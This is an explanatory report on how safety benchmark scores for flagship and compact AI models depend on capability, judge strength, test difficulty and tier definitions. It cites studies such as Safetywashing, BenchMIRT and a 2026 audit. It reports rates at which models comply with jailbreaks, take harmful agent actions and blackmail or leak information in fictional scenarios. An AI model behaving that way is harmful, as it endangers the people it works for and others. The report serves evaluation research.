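They required the auditor and the judge to each be at least as capable as the target, on the grounds that a weaker model cannot reliably probe or grade a stronger one. Their later results on judges give this some support. The smallest judge gave a low or pass rating to 44 per cent of the cases that GPT-5 had rated as critical or high in severity. The M and L judges did so for about 10 per cent, and GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier ratings in this way 4 per cent of the time. These figures measure disagreement with GPT-5, which may itself be wrong, but the smallest judge is unlikely to have been right in most of the cases where the larger ones all saw a serious failure.

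A judge that missed 44 per cent of every model's failures would not change a ranking. If two models fail in 10 and 5 per cent of cases, it would report 5.6 and 2.8 per cent, a smaller gap in the same order. The order can change only if the judge misses a larger share of one model's failures than of another's. Suppose it misses 10 per cent of a compact model's failures, because they are obvious, and 44 per cent of a flagship's. If the compact model fails in 8 per cent of cases and the flagship in 10, the judge reports 7.2 and 5.6 per cent, and the flagship looks safer. Gautam and colleagues' 44 per cent is an overall figure, so it supports the claim that small judges miss serious failures but does not show that they miss more of them in stronger models.

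The choice of auditor may matter more than the choice of judge. Gautam and colleagues found that stronger auditors lowered the scores of both safety-trained targets and targets modified to remove their tendency to refuse. They also measured how much each role contributed to the variation in scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used only the smaller models, the target contributed 0.52, the auditor 0.28 and the judge 0.25. After they added GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, the target contributed 0.46, the auditor 0.39 and the judge 0.18. They argue that a judge's strictness affects the scores of both models being compared, so it largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, but that different auditors can change the difference. In the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, o3's advantage on misuse also disappeared when a different AI agent did the testing.

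When a comparison crosses tiers, the rule requires the auditor and judge to be at least as capable as the strongest model being compared. This is easy to satisfy when all the models are compact. For the most capable flagship, the only qualified judge may be the model itself or a close rival, and AI judges are known to favour their own answers. Fixed checks like those in AgentHarm partly avoid this problem, because a program can check whether an agent sent an email without assessing the agent's reasons.

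Lumen-bench used such checks before passing a case to its judge, o4-mini. That judge is weaker than some of the models it graded, which would break the Norwegian rule. But Bonás and colleagues established by a mechanical count that three of the graded models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, did not use a tool substantively in any of their 6,480 harmful test cases. A stronger judge therefore could not have found harmful tool use in those cases.

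### Floors and ceilings

Those three models all have a harmful-action rate of zero in Lumen-bench, so the test cannot rank them. When a test is too easy, models cluster at the *ceiling*, the best possible safety score, which is also the *floor* of the harmful-action rate. This makes a less safe model look as safe as the others. Well-trained models tend to reach the ceiling on tests of blunt requests, while weak models can reach it on tests that require a lot of skill because they fail at the tasks.

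When Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with a single jailbreak, half of the models refused every request and tied for first place with perfect scores. When the researchers averaged the results of three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. After adjusting for capability, the new scores also correlated more strongly with AgentHarm's (0.72 instead of 0.50), which suggests that the ties had hidden real differences.

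Chance makes the problem worse when the test is short. With 50 prompts, a model whose true harmful-action rate is 1 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance of a perfect score, and one whose true rate is 0.1 per cent has about a 95 per cent chance. The two will often tie, so the score will often fail to show that the first is ten times as likely to do harm. After 50 prompts without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

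Harder conditions can bring the differences back. Bonás and colleagues ran each scenario once with instructions to behave ethically and once without them. The average harmful-action rate was 2.8 per cent with the instructions and 13.6 per cent without. With the instructions, 12 of the 30 models had the same rate in Hindi as in English, mostly because both rates were zero. Only four had the same rate without them. Changing the language can have an even larger effect on a single model. With the ethical instructions, Llama-3.1-8B acted harmfully in 1.2 per cent of English cases and 40 per cent of Hindi ones, so a tester who used only English would have placed it close to the best models.

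### Opposite effects in the same test

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and a small change to a test can alter which of them dominates. AgentHarm's results for a flagship and a compact model from each of two developers, all released in 2024, make this visible. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the models with direct requests and again with a standard jailbreak:

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus |
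|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request: refused | 22.0% | 48.9% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Direct request: harm score | 62.5% | 48.4% | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| Jailbreak: refused | 2.3% | 13.6% | 90.5% | 41.7% |
| Jailbreak: harm score on tasks not refused | 69.8% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 77.1% |
| Jailbreak: overall harm score | 68.8% | 72.7% | 6.6% | 45.7% |

With direct requests, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-4o, looks safer than the compact GPT-4o mini because it refuses more than twice as often. The jailbreak removes most of those refusals, and GPT-4o then looks less safe than GPT-4o mini. It still refuses more often, but it completes more of the tasks it accepts. If it had been only as competent as GPT-4o mini on those tasks, its harm score would have been about 60 per cent, and it would still have looked safer.

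Anthropic's compact model also looks safer than its flagship under the jailbreak, mainly because it refuses more often. Claude 3 Haiku refused 90.5 per cent of tasks, while Claude 3 Opus refused 41.7 per cent. If Opus were only as competent as Haiku, the 39-point gap between their harm scores would shrink by only about 5 points. The overall scores favour the compact model in both families, so readers need the separate figures for refusal and completion to see that capability caused the reversal at OpenAI but explains very little of the gap at Anthropic.

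## How closely safety scores follow capability

A tester can't reliably tell from a test's description whether higher capability will raise or lower the score. To find out, the tester can run the test on many models and calculate the correlation between their safety scores and their capability. If the correlation is strong, a comparison between a flagship and a compact model mostly reflects their difference in capability, but the models' tiers matter much less if it is weak.

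### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the correlation between safety scores and capability for dozens of benchmarks. The title is their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which a developer can easily do if a safety score rises whenever models get stronger.

They built one capability number per model from 12 benchmarks on subjects such as common sense, medicine and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then found the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most from model to model:

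capability score = weight 1 × result 1 + … + weight 12 × result 12

The capability score gives the most weight to benchmarks that agree most with the others. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, it captured 70.8 per cent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen1.5-0.5B, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings as a percentage. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two orders are the same, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

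To decide what counts as high, they looked at tests that measure much the same thing. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent, and the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low. This table sorts the main results for chat models by that line and puts the strongly negative ones in a column of their own:

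| Area | Above 40% | Between −40% and 40% | Below −40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | | |
| Ethics | ETHICS 82.2% | | MACHIAVELLI −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ (clear questions) 76.8%, Winogender 75.6% | Discrim-Eval 33.2%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, BBQ (ambiguous questions) −37.3% | |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) 81.2% | | |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY 88.8%, GPQA 77.7% | | |
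| Calibration | Brier score 95.5% | Calibration error 20.1% | |
| Altered or misleading text | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, AdvGLUE++ 45.8% | | |
| Jailbreaks | | GCG −28.4%, human-written −31.4% | TAP −42.8% |
| Dangerous knowledge (WMDP) | | | Chemistry −81.1%, cybersecurity −86.0%, biology −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks are closely tied to capability. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA and QuALITY, for example, test science and reading comprehension, but the study includes them because researchers use them in experiments on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

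The paper also describes the negative correlations for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low. This suits the paper's purpose, because a developer can't advertise a capability gain as safety progress if it lowers the safety score. But in a comparison between tiers, a strong negative correlation distorts the result as much as a strong positive one. For example, WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, and every right answer lowers the safety score, so compact models look safer because they know less.

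### What a low correlation can still do

A correlation of 40 per cent, or 0.4, can still decide many comparisons. Suppose capability and safety scores both follow bell curves, and developers of strong and weak models take equal care over safety. The chance that the more capable of two models gets the better safety score is then:

| Correlation | Two models picked at random | Two models far apart in capability |
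|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 97% |

"Far apart" here means two standard deviations, about the distance between Qwen1.5-110B and Qwen1.5-4B in the study. With no correlation, every figure would be 50 per cent. A tester who dismisses a correlation of 0.4 as "low" therefore gives the flagship a considerable advantage.

Comparing models within one tier weakens the correlation between capability and safety scores, even on a test where that correlation is strong. If capability varies only a third as much within a tier as across all the models, a correlation of 0.8 across all the models falls to about 0.4 within the tier. The smaller differences in capability within a tier also affect the scores less.

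The correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.7. The range should be wider still, because eight of the 26 are closely related Qwen1.5 models.

### Tests of knowledge and tests of behaviour

More capable models tend to do better on tests of knowledge, even when the subject is ethics or bias. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises ordinary moral norms, and its correlation with capability is 82.2 per cent. The sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats the answer the user wants to hear, and the more capable chat models did this more often. Ren and colleagues class both tests as machine ethics, but a tester who measured one and assumed the other followed the same pattern would get the direction wrong. They suggest that the tests differ because one measures knowledge of what is right and the other measures the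 tendency to do it, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring.

BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, shows a similar split. The correlation with capability is 76.8 per cent on the half of its questions that contain enough information to settle the answer, and −37.3 per cent on the ambiguous half. The designers included the clear questions as a point of comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the clear questions as a safety measure.

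A scoring formula can also create a correlation. A model is well *calibrated* if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, while another is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term of the Brier score is 0 for each. The second term is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one. Lower scores are better, so the stronger model appears better calibrated. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy. Dropping the second term and taking the square root of the first gives the calibration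 error, which had a correlation of 20.1 per cent with accuracy.

How closely scores on tests of resistance to attack follow capability depends on the kind of attack. Older tests, which use typos, reworded sentences and misleading passages, largely measure how well a model reads. Better reading comprehension doesn't help a model much against jailbreaks if it has no tendency to refuse.

### How safety training changes the correlation

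Ren and colleagues also tested 27 *base models*, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. They say that using base models generally makes little difference, but their appendix contains some large exceptions:

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct harmful requests | −65.5% | −18.2% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |
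| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 30.8% | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI, ethical violations in text games | 8.3% | −52.9% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| WMDP, all subjects | −90.6% | −88.6% |

More capable base models did worse on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, probably because base models rarely refuse and the more capable ones give more usable answers. This link is much weaker among chat models. Base and chat models hardly differ on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, which suggests that ordinary chat training teaches a model to refuse without removing what it knows.

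These differences bear on an objection that a reader called shash42 raised to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the post that presented the study on the forum LessWrong. More capable models are usually newer, and their developers had more safety research to draw on. A correlation may therefore reflect how the field has developed more than it reflects the benchmark. If developers started to remove dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's correlation would turn positive even though the test had not changed. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models with a lot of safety training.

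Replying for the study, adamk accepted that the correlations do not show a causal link and that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks are used. The study does not claim that the correlations will hold for stronger models or for models with new kinds of safety training. According to adamk, the method makes most sense when all the models come from one class, trained with the same mix of techniques, or even from one family.

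The objection is weak for tests of knowledge. Base models have had little or no safety training, yet their correlations are 70.3 per cent on ETHICS and 69.7 per cent on TruthfulQA, so better safety training in newer models can't be the main cause of the correlation. The objection is stronger for HarmBench, where the correlation depends heavily on whether the models have had chat training. A tester who wants to adjust a jailbreak score therefore needs a correlation from models trained much like the ones being compared.

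Another reader, nostalgebraist, asked about the paper's use of the slope of the fitted line as well as the correlation. The difference matters because capability adjustment relies on the slope. If the harmful-action rate falls steadily from 3 per cent in the weakest model to 2 per cent in the strongest, the correlation is perfect, but capability can account for at most one percentage point of any gap between models. MACHIAVELLI is close to this case because its scores changed little from model to model. In reply, adamk agreed that it would be more natural to report how much a benchmark's scores vary across models.

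### The 2026 audit

The chat models in *Safetywashing* were all open-weight and dated from 2024 or earlier. In their July 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They measured capability by averaging each model's standardised MMLU and GPQA results.

The link with capability depended on how they scored the same answers. The labels that 20 models gave to agents' records in R-Judge produced these correlations:

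| Measure on R-Judge | With MMLU | With GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the main published measure | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Accuracy on unsafe records | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Accuracy on safe records (specificity) | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the last two rows, yet it follows capability more closely than either, probably because a model can do well on one kind of record just by favouring one label. Mistral Nemo, the weakest of 18 models on GPQA, recognised 80 per cent of the safe records but fewer than half of the unsafe ones. The much stronger GPT-4.1 recognised 61 per cent of the safe records and about 90 per cent of the unsafe ones. Averaging the two accuracies cancels most of a model's preference for one label, so the result mainly reflects how well the model distinguishes safe records from unsafe ones, which depends on capability. A tester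 who saw only specificity, the accuracy on safe records, would conclude that R-Judge scores have almost nothing to do with capability.

The audit also compared capability with behaviour outside the agent benchmarks. One test put each model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded 100 decisions. Another used 50 forbidden requests with three jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues later repeated both on a larger roster that included newer models from 12 developers:

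| Test | Models from 2024–25 | Expanded roster |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Among the earlier models, the more capable ones were better at the customer-service work but no better at avoiding blackmail and leaks. The gap between the two tasks' correlations with capability remained when the researchers removed any one model or developer. The correlation for blackmail and leaks, −0.44, is much less certain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.85 to +0.09. Among the 19 added models it was +0.07, which brought the overall correlation to −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. The data therefore do not establish whether more capable models blackmail and leak more or less than others.

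They also don't show that the relationship changed between the two rosters, because the interval for the change includes zero too. The blackmail and leaking halves of the test agreed only moderately, so measurement noise may partly explain the weak correlation. The evidence on jailbreaks is slightly stronger. The interval for the expanded roster runs from +0.03 to +0.60, which suggests that more capable models resist jailbreaks somewhat better, though the effect could be negligible.

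### Why a correlation of −0.64 disappeared

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only +0.02 between specificity on R-Judge (recognising harmless behaviour) and safety on AgentHarm (refusing harmful tasks). Early in the audit, with only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two.

Chance is the simplest explanation. Even if two scores are unrelated, about one in seven samples of seven models will show a correlation of at least 0.64 in either direction. The researchers checked this by drawing random groups of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

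Correlations are unstable in small samples because each model has so much influence. Suppose two tests rank every model in the same order, and then the top model on one of them drops to the bottom. With seven models the correlation falls from 1 to 0.25, but with 18 it falls only to 0.68.

Eighteen models is also a small sample. The estimate of +0.02 has a margin of error of nearly 0.5 in each direction, and removing one developer's models moved it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer. The apparent trade-off is gone, but the data are still consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction. The correlation between specificity and MMLU also shrank, from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. A tester with fewer than ten models should therefore not use their own data to decide whether a safety score depends on capability.

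### Differences between developers

Wang and colleagues found that developers differed a great deal on both behaviour tests, even after adjusting for capability. They ranked 33 models from seven developers by safety, removed the part of each rank that capability predicted, and measured how much the remainder differed by developer. On a scale from 0 (the developer explains none of the remaining variation) to 1 (it explains all of it), the result was 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks. When they left out one developer at a time, the result ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for blackmail and leaks and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks.

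Capability explains much less. The squared correlation, which gives the share of variation explained, is about 3 per cent for blackmail and leaks on the expanded roster and 12 per cent for jailbreaks. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Among three models with almost equal capability scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99 per cent of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 in 19 per cent.

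This suggests that these tests can detect differences between developers that capability doesn't explain, but it does not show that safety training causes those differences. The adjustment relies on MMLU and GPQA, which measure knowledge and reasoning in exam questions, so models could still differ in their skill at agent tasks. Developers also differ in data and product design, and each contributed only a few models.

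The audit also gives the correlation between capability and safety within each developer's own range:

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

In these figures, the larger model is the safer choice from OpenAI or Anthropic and the riskier one from Google, Meta or Mistral, but this pattern could be due to chance. Even if safety and capability scores were unrelated, a set of four models would have a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, three times out of four. The table can't show that the developers differ in this respect, or that one slope would fit them all, which is what a capability adjustment usually assumes.

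### Item response theory

The correlations so far treat each benchmark as one number, but the questions inside a benchmark can measure different things. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, analyses the answers question by question. It estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is from the same set of results. In a common version, the chance that a model gives the right answer is:

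chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

*Discrimination* is how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 0 passes 12 per cent of the time, one with an ability of 1 passes half the time, and one with an ability of 2 passes 88 per cent of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the rates would be 38, 50 and 62 per cent, so the question would separate the models much less. In a safety test, the "right" answer is whatever response the benchmark rewards, such as a refusal, so "ability" can be a tendency to refuse and need not involve any skill. A version with several dimensions estimates several abilities for each model and how much each question depends on each ability.

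Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions and 192 models. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete results. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models, and three explained 77 per cent:

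- *Refusal strictness* links HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third set of harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the opposite end.
- *Truthfulness* links TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- *Contextual harm* links AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

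The contextual-harm factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks grade answers. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC grade by searching for set phrases, a method Souly and colleagues found inaccurate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two factors, because their statistical criteria disagree about whether there is a third.

A single average of these benchmarks would be hard to interpret. A model that refuses more requests of every kind gains on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but loses on OR-Bench-Hard, so its average may barely change. The average correlation among those three benchmarks is −0.18 as published and +0.78 with the OR-Bench-Hard scores reversed.

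The study has no capability benchmark, so it cannot show whether any of the three factors simply measures capability. Truthfulness is the most obvious candidate, since *Safetywashing* reports a correlation of 81.2 per cent between capability and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The models in this study wrote their own answers, though, and a model that writes "I have no comment" is truthful without knowing anything. When Ren and colleagues had chat models write answers, the correlation was 32.8 per cent for truthfulness alone and 72.9 per cent for truthfulness combined with being informative.

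The study's selection of models also limits its conclusions about tiers. It includes the compact GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano but not GPT-5. Claude Opus 4, the only Anthropic flagship on the list, lacked results on at least one benchmark and so was left out of the search for factors. However, the method could make testing more models affordable. The researchers chose each question based on a model's previous answers, which let them estimate its score on several benchmarks from about ten questions and cut the cost by 97 to 99 per cent.

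### Separating safety from reasoning

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, jointly analyzes the results of 100 open-weight models on six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions in total. Ai2 did not label the benchmarks as reasoning or safety in the data it gave the program. The program found two main dimensions, one that lined up with the reasoning benchmarks and one that lined up with most of the safety benchmarks. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

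Most of the jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks depended on the safety dimension, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 in size. (Ai2 prints them with a minus sign, presumably because the direction of a statistical dimension is arbitrary.) Their correlations with reasoning were much lower:

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with reasoning |
|---|---|
| BBQ | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.46 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.40 |
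| ToxiGen | 0.40 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 0.27 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 0.20 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 |
| StrongREJECT | −0.16 |
| WMDP | −0.89 |

Reasoning accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation in BBQ scores and 79 per cent in WMDP scores, but only 10 per cent in HarmBench scores. A poor result on BBQ may therefore mean that a model misread the questions. The figures for BBQ and WMDP are probably a little high, because both benchmarks helped define the reasoning dimension that Ai2 then compared them with. Ren and colleagues avoided this circularity by building their capability score only from capability tests.

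Parts of a benchmark can also differ from the whole in how closely they follow capability. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless and test for excessive refusal, and results on these prompts depend more on reasoning than on safety. The same is true of HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text. XSTest has about as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, and its results are split between reasoning and safety. A tester could therefore make a safety score less dependent on capability by reporting such groups of questions separately.

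The two dimensions depend on the benchmarks Ai2 chose, and other benchmarks could produce different dimensions. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and none was a closed flagship. The analysis shows that one can separate refusal from reasoning in open-weight models of that period, but not that the separation holds for agents, since most of these tests evaluate text answers.

### Which scores need capability held fixed

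Four tests appear in more than one of these studies, in similar though not identical versions:

| Test | *Safetywashing*, chat models | *BenchMIRT* | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.89 | |
| BBQ | +0.77 (clear questions only) | +0.85 | |
| HarmBench | −0.18 | +0.32 | |
| StrongREJECT | | −0.16 | +0.08, then +0.34 |

The studies found similarly strong effects of capability on scores for WMDP and BBQ's clear questions. The effect is weak on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and its direction differs between studies.

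Testers should hold capability fixed when scores depend on knowledge or reasoning. Such tests include recognising moral norms, answering factual questions, judging records of what agents did, and answering bias questions that have a correct answer. They also include tests of dangerous knowledge, on which weaker models score better. But holding capability fixed may leave little to compare. On WMDP, everything other than capability, including chance, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores. A tester who wants to rank developers by how they train their models would therefore usually do better with a different test.

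Comparing models across tiers is more defensible on tests of whether chat models refuse harmful requests or resist jailbreaks. Capability explained no more than about 16 per cent of the variation on any of these tests in *BenchMIRT*, and the audit found large differences between developers after adjustment. Capability can still decide a close result. At a correlation of 0.34 between capability and safety scores, a flagship would beat a much weaker model about 70 per cent of the time if their developers took equal care. A gap of two or three points between a flagship and a compact model is therefore weak evidence about training, but a gap of 40 points is unlikely to come from capability alone.

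The evidence is too thin to exempt tests of blackmail, leaks, sycophancy or power-seeking from the need to fix the model tier. Among chat models, the correlations with capability were mostly negative, but the one that researchers measured again on a larger set of models moved towards zero. Tests that give agents credit for each completed step of a harmful task need separate treatment, because a failed attempt counts as safe.

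Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. The sign of that correlation matters most. In the earlier example, model M's harmful-action rate was 6 points higher than model N's, and its capability score was 10 points higher. If the harmful-action rate actually falls by 0.3 points for each point of capability, the gap at equal capability is 9 points. A tester who assumes that the rate rises by 0.3 points will report a gap of 3, which is further from the truth than the unadjusted gap of 6.

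## Ways to define a tier, and how well each predicts safety scores

Testers who compare models within a tier to hold capability fixed have defined tiers by price, developers' labels, size and capability, and these definitions often conflict. For example, Lumen-bench sorts models by price and puts GPT-4.1 in the most expensive of four tiers, while a study of tool use follows the developers' labels and puts it in the middle of three.

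A tier definition works well if models in the same tier would get similar safety scores when their developers train them with equal care. Nobody can observe this directly, but published results show how much scores vary within and between tiers. If scores vary almost as much within a tier as across all the models, fixing the tier does little to make a comparison fairer, either because the definition groups dissimilar models or because capability has little effect on the test scores.

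### Price

Price is public, and nearly every model that a customer can use has one. Bonás and colleagues used it to sort the 30 models in Lumen-bench. They combined each model's two prices, in dollars per million tokens, into one:

blended price = 0.25 × input price + 0.75 × output price

Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 for input and $5 for output, for example, so its blended price was $4. The benchmark's cases differ in the pressure on the model as well as in language and instructions. Some add a claim, for instance, that the legal department has already approved the request. The harmful-action rates over all 6,480 cases per model were:

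| Price tier | Blended price | Models | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | up to $0.28 | 9 | 2.53% | 8.13% | 0.39–27.55% |
| Low | $0.32–0.98 | 7 | 6.03% | 12.90% | 0.08–42.28% |
| Mid | $1.14–2.28 | 8 | 4.34% | 9.95% | 0.05–45.99% |
| Premium | over $2.28 | 6 | 0.17% | 0.51% | 0.00–1.50% |

The premium models did much better than the rest, but the other three tiers do not follow price order, since the budget models have a lower median harmful-action rate than either middle tier. Price and harmful-action rate have a rank correlation of −0.38, so price accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the ranking.

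The weights in the formula are a convention, and most of the models had far more input than output in this test. However, all 30 models would stay in the same tiers if input had three times the weight of output instead and each tier kept the same number of models.

Models at similar prices can behave completely differently. In the mid tier, GPT-5-mini ($1.56) acted harmfully in 0.05 per cent of cases and Qwen3-14B ($1.14) in 46 per cent. There are exceptions across tiers too. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, at $0.24, had a rate of 0.56 per cent, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, at $0.32, had a rate of 0.23 per cent. Both did better than Sabiá-4, a premium model at $3.25, which had a rate of 1.22 per cent. (Sabiá-4 comes from Maritaca AI, where several of the researchers work.)

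The premium tier's advantage may also have little to do with capability. Five of its six models are closed, while all nine budget models are open-weight. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. The developer of a closed model can charge whatever customers will pay. Price tiers therefore partly separate closed models from open ones, and the developers of closed models may put more work into safety training.

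Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's compact model, falls in the premium price tier beside GPT-5.4, which cost three times as much. Both had a harmful-action rate of zero, but Haiku completed only 61 of the 110 harmless control tasks, compared with 87 for GPT-5.4 and all 110 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, had a blended price of $0.40 in November 2026, which puts it two tiers lower. A tester who kept the same price limits would compare Haiku 4.5 with flagships and Haiku 5.5 with mostly open-weight models, although Anthropic sells both as its compact model.

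Even the order of the tiers depends on the language. With ethical instructions, the budget models had a lower harmful-action rate in English (0.8 per cent) than the low and mid tiers (2.7 and 2.1 per cent). In Hindi they had the highest rate, at 8.4 per cent compared with 5.6 and 5.7. More than half of that Hindi figure comes from Llama-3.1-8B, one of nine models in the tier, so a single model can change a tier's rank.

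### The developers' labels

Developers' own labels avoid price limits altogether. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, followed them in sorting eight models into frontier, mid-tier and small. They planted decoys among the tools that an agent could use. Each decoy resembled a real tool but had one flaw, such as out-of-date data, a required key that the agent did not have, or a boastful description of powers that the task did not need. Each model attempted 120 tasks three times. Its susceptibility is the share of its tool calls that went to decoys, averaged over the tasks, so lower is better:

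| Developer | Frontier model | Susceptibility | Mid-tier model | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | GPT-4.1 | 31.1% |

The two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 29.1 and 37.8 per cent.

The averages follow the order of the labels, at 7.9 per cent for frontier models, 12.9 per cent for mid-tier models and 33.5 per cent for small models. But the difference between frontier and mid-tier depends entirely on GPT-4.1, the most susceptible of the six larger models. If it were counted as top-tier, as it is under Lumen-bench's price limits, the top tier would average 13.7 per cent and the middle tier less than 4 per cent, reversing their order. GPT-4.1 was also weak mainly against the boastful decoy, which it picked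 in 58 per cent of the tasks that offered one, while the small models fell for nearly every kind of decoy.

Among the six larger models in the study, differences between developers account for 87 per cent of the variation in susceptibility, while differences between the frontier and mid-tier labels account for 5 per cent. Anand and Chattaraj caution that the effects of developer and tier partly overlap. This is a serious problem for the small models, whose developers have no larger model in the study. It is less serious for the other six, because each of their three developers has one frontier and one mid-tier model. But with only one model per developer in each tier, the results can't show whether GPT-4.1 is typical of OpenAI's mid-tier models.

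Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the higher-tier Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their 95 per cent confidence intervals (2 to 6 and 3 to 7 per cent) overlap too much to show which is safer. The difference was clearer in a second version of the test, which put all six kinds of decoy in every task. Flash used a decoy in 10 of 360 runs and Pro in 45.

Task success predicts resistance to decoys better than the labels do, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across the eight models. Part of this correlation is built in, because an agent that picks a decoy is more likely to fail the task. But skill should also matter more here than in a test of refusals, because choosing the wrong tool is a mistake rather than misconduct.

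Labels also change meaning when a developer adds new model classes. Anand and Chattaraj classify Claude Opus 4.8 as a frontier model, but Anthropic already had a class above Opus when it released Opus 4.8.

### A flagship and a compact model from one family

Comparing a compact model with its own developer's flagship removes differences between developers. This is how de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, examined the security of code that language models write. They used 119 programming tasks and 100 programs per task from each of 32 models. One set of tests checks whether a program works, and another runs it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. Their main measure is the difference between two shares:

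security gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

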